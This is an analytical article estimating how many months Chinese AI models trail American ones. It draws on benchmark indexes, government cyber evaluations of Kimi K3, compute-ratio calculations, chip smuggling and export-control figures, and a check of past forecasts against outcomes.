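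*On Kimi K3* points out that the preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. By this measure, K3 was about as good as the trend predicted for a leading Chinese model in July.

### The choice of benchmarks

In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. None of the 35 tested cyber skills, long documents or advanced mathematics. Counting wins also leaves out the margin of each result and the difficulty of each test.

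An independent index doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to choose the tests and their weights. In July, agentic tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's index for general ability.

K3 did worse on Epoch AI's index than its score on the Artificial Analysis index would predict, which is one sign that the choice of tests matters. Judging by earlier models, its Artificial Analysis score should correspond to about 158.3 on Epoch AI's index, but it scored 155.5. The 2.8-point shortfall is about 2.4 months of progress, more than half the difference between the two estimates of K3's lag. The conversion is imprecise, though, and its 80% range of 154.5 to 162.0 includes K3's actual score.

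If the current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's.

Tuning a model to popular tests could produce the same pattern. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected Moonshot of this, but he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Tests with unpublished questions or answers are better evidence than his suspicion. In October, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of such tests in its index from 45% to 60%, according to a column in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). On the new version, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the best American one. In early September, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on the old version, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Tuning is only one possible cause of the change, because the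 new version also has more long, complex tasks and newer American models may have widened the gap.

### Differences between skills

K3 was ahead of every American model at building web pages and more than seven months behind at mathematics. People comparing web pages built by different models rated K3 at 1,679 and Fable 5 at 1,631, so they would prefer K3's page about 57 times in 100. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports both results. K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath.

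UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's cyber skills together and found it well below the best American models. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, with credit for reaching intermediate stages. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Comparing only the two open-weight scores would show K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 but not its failure to reach this stage.

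The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The lag was a little over three months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, if a Chinese model has to complete the attack only once. If it has to do so as reliably as the best American models, K3 did not end the lag. The two institutes gave no lag in months for K3, and they called their results preliminary because they could run only some of their usual tests.

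### The UK institute's cyber lag

AISI estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months by testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, then looking for older closed models with similar success rates. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience.

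GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4 Pro, released in April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put the lag at four to five months. On the long simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on this attack was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them.

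GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched only closed models that came out before April's jump in cyber capability. A backward-looking lag of four to seven months therefore can't show how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI warns against using it that way. Companies that want to fix their software before anyone can download such a model need the forward-looking figure.

### Percentages and score ceilings

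Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 is the gap of 39 Arena points divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the same gap between the same models would become 8.4%, so the percentage can't be converted into months.

The rating gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk a lot. In May 2023 the best American model was rated above 1,300 points and the best Chinese one below 1,000, according to *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). With a gap that large, people would choose the American model's answer at least 85 times in 100. By March 2026, that had fallen to 56.

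Tests with a maximum score cause a different problem. Suppose one country is always six months behind another, and both countries' scores rise along the same S-curve towards 100%.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 | 46% |
| 6 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 32% |
| 12 | 88% | 73% | 15 | 17% |
| 18 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 8% |
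| 24 | 98% | 95% | 3 | 3% |

The gap falls from 46% to 3% although the follower hasn't gained a day.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, has reported a similar decline. It put the Chinese shortfall at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported that the shortfall was about 3% by October, down from 15% earlier in the year. A constant lag could produce such a decline, but in the table the fall from 17% to 3% takes a full year. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures fell faster, so the lag itself may also have shortened.

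Converting scores into odds removes most of the distortion near a ceiling. When scaling01 did this to the Artificial Analysis scores, the converted scores predicted Epoch AI's scores with 37% less error on average. But Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, still had faster peak rates of progress than the American companies, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain their gains on the Artificial Analysis index.

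### Token budgets and effort

Moonshot ran all of K3's published tests at maximum effort, and Mowshowitz notes that this typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. K3 would probably look weaker under equal token limits. Plotting each model's score against the tokens it used would show how much the result depends on the token budget.

The token budget doesn't always affect the estimated lag. AISI initially allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short cyber tasks. When it allowed 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

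Models given the same token limit can also cost very different amounts to run. A network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. If each V4 Pro attempt had a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, and cost little to check, the attacker would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The estimated lag would then be shorter at equal spending than at equal tokens.

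Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. In the joint tests of K3, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is the right way to compare what the models can do, but a criminal using the public versions has to get past those safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in what criminals can use may therefore be smaller than the difference in test scores.

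### Unreleased models and delayed releases

The lead also depends on whether Mythos Preview counts and, if it does, whether to date it from its internal use on 24 February or its announcement on 7 April. The table shows the lead under each choice, measured from the first American model better than K3 to the day Moonshot announced K3.

| Treatment of Mythos Preview | Lead on the Artificial Analysis index | Lead on Epoch AI's index |
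|---|---|---|
| Left out | 37 days (1.2 months) | 133 days (4.4 months) |
| Dated from its announcement | 100 days (3.3 months) | 133 days (4.4 months) |
| Dated from internal use | 142 days (4.7 months) | 142 days (4.7 months) |

The left-hand column assumes that Mythos Preview would have beaten K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. This is likely, because Fable 5 beat K3 on that index and is about as capable as Mythos Preview.

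Including Mythos Preview almost quadruples the lead on the Artificial Analysis index, where no released American model beat K3 until June. It adds only nine days on Epoch AI's index, because OpenAI had released a model better than K3 by early March. Dating Mythos Preview from internal use makes the two indexes agree, because it is then the first American model ahead of K3 on both.

But Moonshot's staff must also have had K3 before the public did. If they had it six weeks early, the lead between the two internal dates would be 100 days instead of 142.

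The forward-looking lag also depends on which date is used for Mythos Preview. Scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will reach its estimated level in March 2027, 11 months after it was announced and more than 12 months after internal use began. Moonshot's own trend brings that forward to late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The same analysis therefore puts China about five months behind looking backwards and nine to eleven months behind looking forwards.

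Safety testing delays model releases. scaling01 thinks American developers test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could make the true American lead about a month longer than the public lead, measured by release dates. Outsiders can see the delay only when a developer reveals when it finished a model or began using it. Clark describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, for developers to share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. If such a review delayed every American release by 30 days and no Chinese ones, the public lead would shrink by a month while the true lead stayed the same.

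### Estimates at the end of 2026

The best-supported estimate of the Chinese lag in general ability in December 2026 is about four to six months. Some estimates published since September are shorter.

| Published | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September | 4.4 months | Mozilla's trend for open and closed models on METR's time horizons |
| October | 2 to 3 months | Judgement of Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University |
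| November | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek researchers' internal estimate of their company's lag |
| December | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index called Progress Index v1 |

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, the report's estimate is close to K3's lag on Epoch AI's index. Zhang gave the lowest estimate to China Daily without describing a measurement.

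The 93-day figure, from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), is the time K3.1 Pro took to match one closed American model. It equals the lag behind the frontier only if no other American model had reached that level earlier.

The lag probably grew during the autumn. Between late October and early December, the top American score on the new Artificial Analysis index rose from 58 to 65, while the top Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. Huxiu contrasts the resulting 18-point gap with a four-point gap in January, but Artificial Analysis changed the index in between.

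Converting the eighteen-point gap into a precise lag would require scores for older American models on the new version. The gap would equal about three and a half months at the American pace of those six weeks, or seven months at half that pace. But the backward-looking lag keeps growing while Chinese models barely improve, so a lag of four and a half months in late October could have become nearly six by early December.

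In late November, the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a longer lag of "up to nine months". The figure probably came from an estimate that The News International had reported the day before in *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). In October, DeepSeek's researchers had estimated internally that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they completely lost access to distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. **The nine-month figure is therefore a conditional forecast**, and Chinese developers had not lost all such access when the headline appeared.

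Slower releases could also lengthen the lag. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to double from six months to at least a year if it loses access to overseas computing power, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, a one-year interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag.

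Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone deciding whether American companies should slow down needs an estimate of China's lag after a slowdown more than an estimate of its current lag. The lag after a slowdown depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from American models and chips.

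## Converting a compute advantage into months

Another way to estimate a lead is to start from its causes. If one country has ten times the compute of another, a short formula gives the number of months it should be ahead. The formula also roughly converts the effects of smuggled chips, export controls and training on American models' outputs into months.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen reference date. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since then, a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

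### The formula and its inputs

Suppose the leader's effective compute multiplies by G every year, and the follower has 1/R as much as the leader. L years ago, the leader had 1/G^L of what it has now. The lag is the value of L at which that equals the follower's present amount, so G^L = R. Taking logarithms and converting to months gives

Lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln G

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, G is 12. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. The rate for algorithms is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all roughly threefold or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, counting better training data as well as better algorithms. With fivefold growth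 in compute, G is 15 if algorithms improve threefold and 50 if they improve tenfold.

| Follower's effective compute | Lag if G = 12 | Lag if G = 15 | Lag if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 5.3 months | 4.9 months | 3.4 months |
| A tenth | 11.1 months | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |
| A hundredth | 22.2 months | 20.4 months | 14.1 months |

Over the whole range of 2 to 50 for algorithms, a tenfold disadvantage could mean anything from five months to a year.

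The formula can also convert a lead in months into a compute ratio: R = G^(lag/12). Bessent's lead of three to six months corresponds to 1.9 to 3.5 times the effective compute if G is 12, 2.0 to 3.9 times if it is 15, and 2.7 to 7.1 times if it is 50. The hundredfold difference that his exponents suggest would equal six months only if effective compute grew 10,000-fold a year, so the exponents and the lead in months can't describe the same gap.

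If R and G stay the same, so does the lag. This holds for any curve on which capability rises with effective compute, including a logarithmic one. A leader that builds far larger data centres every year does not extend its lead if the follower's compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the follower's grows tenfold, the lag lengthens by 1.8 months a year.

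A general slowdown in compute growth would also lengthen the lag. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only temporarily, by using a larger share of them or running for longer. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, a tenfold compute disadvantage would eventually mean a lag of 13.7 months instead of 10.2.

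### American and Chinese computing power

In April Bessent said he had seen studies projecting that America would have "70 or 80%" of global computing power in a few years. He thought its share had risen from 30-something percent to "the 50s".

**America already had the share of AI chips that Bessent was predicting.** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A year before Bessent spoke, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the two countries' shares at about 75% and 15% for the systems in its dataset. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also puts the American share at roughly 75%. Bessent may have been thinking of a broader measure, such as data centres of all kinds.

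The Chinese share depends more on what the analyst counts. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute and five American companies owned over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include both and estimated that China could use the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of the world total of about 20 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures based only on verified Chinese systems are lower bounds.

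America therefore has between 5 and 14 times as much AI compute as China. If effective compute differed by the same ratio, China would lag by 7 to 12 months with G at 15, or 5 to 8 months with G at 50. The measured lag in general ability is about 4 to 6 months. The faster algorithmic progress implied by a G of 50 can explain much of the difference between the predicted and measured lags, but if G is closer to 15, something else must be keeping Chinese models close.

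### Concentrating compute on one model

No developer puts a whole country's chips into one model. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide, which puts OpenAI's share at about 11%. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users, and in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

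A follower can make up for having fewer chips by giving more of them to its best model. If one Chinese laboratory had a fifth of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million chips, OpenAI would have only 3.1 times as many, and the lag would be about five months with G at 15. Perhaps few Chinese laboratories have that many. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution described start-ups as particularly short of compute.

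A company with less total compute than a rival can still do a larger training run by concentrating its compute. At the end of 2025, the American company SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute, yet its model Grok 4 had the largest known training run.

A single Chinese site could also come fairly close to that size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, the site would perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, more than half as many as training Grok 4 took. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so 40% may be optimistic, and the run would leave no capacity for anything else.

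### How efficiency gains help leaders and followers

Better chips and algorithms also help followers catch up, but not as simply as it may seem. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model training in two stages. Money buys operations at a rate that depends on the hardware, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. As both improve, they have two effects:

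- The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect raises the level that a given budget can reach, including the leader's budget.

A follower can therefore keep reaching the leader's old levels without ever catching up. Suppose the leader spends $100 million on each new model and the follower spends $10 million. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute per dollar grows about 4.5-fold annually. The follower then reaches the leader's present level in 18 months, by which time the leader has also made 18 months of progress.

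If both increase their spending 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI says training costs are rising, the lag is about ten months, because the follower needs less time to make up a tenfold shortfall. If only the leader increases its spending, the lag grows by about five and a half months every year. Pilz and colleagues think the second case is closer to what has happened, since the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others.

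The model has exceptions. If performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader eventually can't improve much further and followers catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. Leaders can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. With G at 15, secret methods that doubled the leader's efficiency would add about three months to its lead, until rivals found the methods themselves or hired people who knew them.

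Chinese laboratories also invent and publish their own methods. Chan gives the example of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai has adopted to reduce the computation and memory a model needs. American developers can read the same papers, so publication helps a follower most when the leader does not publish in return.

It is unclear whether efficiency gains favour leaders or followers overall. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also become more effective with scale, they favour whoever has the most compute. But these experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier training run.

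Followers also have an advantage, because they only need to reach a level someone else has already reached. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the compute needed to do this falls by much more than a factor of three each year. One commenter on it thought 60 was too high but agreed that three was too low.

### Distillation

A follower can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

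Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. An earlier Anthropic report attributed such campaigns to several laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns. All three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, but Anthropic also cites Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

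It is harder to establish how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories than that they use it. Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own. A better indication is the DeepSeek researchers' forecast that the lag would be nine months without distillation, instead of three to six. If they are right, distillation is worth three to six months, or about two to four times the effective compute with G at 15.

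Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model. The restricted release of Mythos Preview should have made it much harder to distil than a model anyone can use through an account. Restricting access can protect a lead, but it also keeps the model from most honest users.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute inside China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

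Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The alleged cases alone come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from one prosecution over servers made by the American company Supermicro. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Trade records are also suspicious, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

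Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling them. ChinaTalk's total consists of about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from abroad, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and just over a million rented in other countries. American law covers the sale of chips but generally not remote access to them. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

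ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of communication delays. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia on chips they could not legally import.

The formula roughly estimates what these chips are worth. The last row of the table shows the opposite policy, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that such sales in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so each H200 counts as one H100.

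| Change | China's compute, in H100-equivalents | Effect on the lag if G = 15 | Effect on the lag if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing smuggled chips | 2.8 to 2.4 million | +0.8 months | +0.5 months |
| Losing rented chips | 2.8 to 1.8 million | +2.0 months | +1.4 months |
| Losing both | 2.8 to 1.4 million | +3.3 months | +2.3 months |
| Buying three million H200s | 2.8 to 5.8 million | −3.2 months | −2.2 months |

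These figures assume that every laboratory's training compute changes in proportion to the national total. A company that trains its best model entirely on rented chips would lose far more. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain. If G is 15, losing the smuggled chips would add 2.3 months with Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million, instead of 0.8.

### Whether controls can lengthen the lead

In its essay, Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has left loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

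An elevenfold advantage alone is worth 7 to 11 months, below Anthropic's range. On Epoch AI's figures of 72% and 10%, America already has about seven times as much compute as China, and raising that to eleven times would add less than two months. Adding that to the nine months that DeepSeek's researchers thought possible without distillation gives a lead of about 11 months.

With G at 15, a two-year lead would require the leader to have 225 times as much effective compute as the follower. The gap could approach that size if China depended almost entirely on its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A hundredfold gap is worth 14 to 20 months. But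 China has other chipmakers and already owns many foreign chips, so controls would have to work almost perfectly for years to produce a gap that wide.

Chan, who testified a month before the essay appeared, supports controls but expects less from them. He thinks they have slowed Chinese laboratories in the near term but pushed China to build a chip industry that America can't cut off. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023. Controls also encourage smuggling. After the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, the Financial Times reported over a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips in about three months.

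Supporters of controls can answer that the drawback is years away. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and Chan doesn't expect Chinese chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future. A stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s may be acceptable if the aim is a larger lead in 2028, but it is a bad tradeoff if the lead has to last longer than that.

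The chip shortage is another argument for controls. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, found that chip production had become a binding limit on building AI data centres. The Institute for Progress argues that each H200 made for China uses manufacturing capacity that could have produced newer chips for American buyers, so America loses more computing power than China gains. This argument would weaken if production caught up with demand.

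Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because Chinese models compete with its own. Its case may still be right, but the figure of 12 to 24 months is better read as an estimate of what near-complete enforcement might achieve than as a forecast.

### More copies and more experiments

A lag in months compares the best models and leaves out how many copies each country can run. If two countries had identical models but one had seven times the compute, it could check as much software in one week as the other could in seven. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, considers this capacity more important in the long run than the gap between models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Schneider put the rest of the world's compute at 10 to 12 times China's, while Chinese models were only five or six months behind. Training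 a model takes far less compute than serving it to large numbers of users, so a country can train nearly equal models and still have far less capacity to run them.

However, China's disadvantage in running models may be smaller than its disadvantage in H100-equivalents, which measure arithmetic. How fast a model produces text often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but reads memory only twice as fast. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Worldwide capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than raw computing power, 4.6 times in a year compared with 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

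Extra compute also allows more experiments. With a million H100-equivalents, a laboratory could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A follower that puts most of its chips into one model has to test fewer ideas at smaller scales, where some of the best ones may not look useful. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute therefore leads to an advantage in algorithms. If this effect were strong, the Chinese lag should have grown over the past few years, but the measured lag has, if anything, shortened since 2023. Distillation and smuggled chips may have hidden some of the effect.

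## Checking forecasts of the US-China lead against what happened

Executives, officials and researchers have been making public statements about the American lead since at least 2017. They rarely include a calculation based on test scores or compute, but enough time has passed to check many of the statements.

### How to score a claim

To score a claim, an analyst records its date, the speaker's exact words, what the speaker was measuring and any deadline, then compares the claim with the outcome on a measure chosen in advance. One index put Kimi K3 one month behind and another put it six months behind, so an analyst who picked the index afterwards could choose the one that best fits the claim.

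Estimates of the present gap and forecasts of a later one need different checks. If someone said in April 2024 that China was two years behind, that estimate should be compared with the actual lag in April 2024. If they said China would need two years to match the best American model at the time, the forecast should be compared with the date when a Chinese model matched it.

The scores below mainly use Epoch AI's backward-looking lag, which averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and stayed between four and fourteen. Epoch AI calculated this lag afterwards, so nobody in 2023 could have looked it up. For 2026, the scores use CAISI's tests and estimates based on Epoch AI's index. For years before 2023, they use a cruder check of whether any Chinese laboratory had a language model as good as the best American one. This is a little unfair to early forecasters, who mostly had other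 kinds of AI in mind.

### Long-range forecasts, 2017 to 2021

The best-known early forecast was mostly a summary of China's new national AI strategy. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent, Alphabet, told a conference that China would catch up by 2020, be better than America by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was paraphrasing the strategy, though the headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the forecast as his own.

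Schmidt later gave his own forecast in answer to a question. He expected the American lead to continue while China caught up very quickly, so that "in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed America by then. Defense One quoted him as saying "and then" China would catch up, which would put the catching up after the five years, but the transcript has only "and".

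Going by the transcript's wording, Schmidt's forecast was for November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese laboratories had not caught up with American ones in language models by then. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding said in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that they had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Schmidt had qualified the forecast with "possibly", so it was only slightly wrong.

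Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, made a bolder forecast in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) reports that he predicted China would have a slight lead in AI development in five years. Speaking about the book in New York, Lee also said that China could pass America in business AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. The words "could" and "as few as" make the second forecast nearly impossible to prove wrong.

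The five-year forecast was for 2023, when America was clearly ahead in language models. Lee's forecast may have been more accurate for consumer applications, since digital payments, for example, spread very quickly in China. He thought America was at least ten years ahead in basic research but that this lead would help little, because academics publish their work. But by 2023 companies were doing some of the most valuable research, and OpenAI had stopped publishing the design of its best model.

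Lee's view was close to the consensus. Chandler and Gordon (2024), in *The one key difference between the U.S. and China*, recall that in 2018 people generally gave China the edge because it had strong government support and more people, and hence more data. But Ding thought at the time that people were exaggerating China's strength (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*), and he was right about language models.

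In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, published its final report. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work called China "an AI peer in many areas". The letter does not list those areas. By Ding's figures, China was still most of a year from matching GPT-3, so language models were not a good example. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* adds that China had the ability to overtake America within a decade "if current trends do not change".

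The decade runs until 2031, but the condition arguably failed in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips. If the United States is still ahead in 2031, the commission can say that the trends changed, so nobody can score its statement as a forecast, though it may have been a reasonable warning.

### Claims of a lead of years, 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT, the common error was to overestimate the US lead. In June 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". They reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to thought the lag was at least two or three years.

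The lag was probably much shorter than "two or three years". Epoch AI's measure of it has not exceeded fourteen months since the start of 2023. GPT-4 was the best American model when the article appeared, and a Chinese model first passed it eleven months later. Ding's own figure for GPT-3, also published in June 2023, was shorter too.

The article's evidence was good, but it was about models that already existed. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021 that had excited Forbes, had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. The three authors pointed out that it combined several models, which inflated the count, and that Baidu's Ernie Bot had got poor reviews. Ding had looked at 26 language models from China's laboratories and found none trained with the kind of human feedback that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. This evidence explained why China was behind in 2023 but gave little indication of how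 quickly it could copy a method once the method was known. The authors allowed that Chinese developers might start to do better, and their main argument, that America could regulate AI without losing its lead, did not depend on the exact size of the lag.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese technology companies were "possibly two years behind" their US peers (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*). No Chinese model had yet passed GPT-4, which was then almost 13 months old, so Tsai's estimate was about 11 months too high.

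By 2024 Schmidt was saying much the same. He told Bloomberg that year that America was probably two or three years ahead, which he called "an eternity", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. In May, in Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he said China was about two years behind, after reviewing its industry "at some length". The measured lag peaked that month at fourteen months and then fell.

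By the end of the year Schmidt had changed his mind. In a later Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong. He said new Chinese models had appeared in the previous couple of weeks, and it looked to him as if China had caught up or was "very close behind". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports that he told a Harvard audience in November 2024 that America was falling behind.

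Schmidt's estimate of the US lead fell from two years to roughly zero in about six months. The measured lag also fell, but from fourteen months to no less than four. Both times, he was right about the direction but overshot.

### Claims of a lead of months, from 2025

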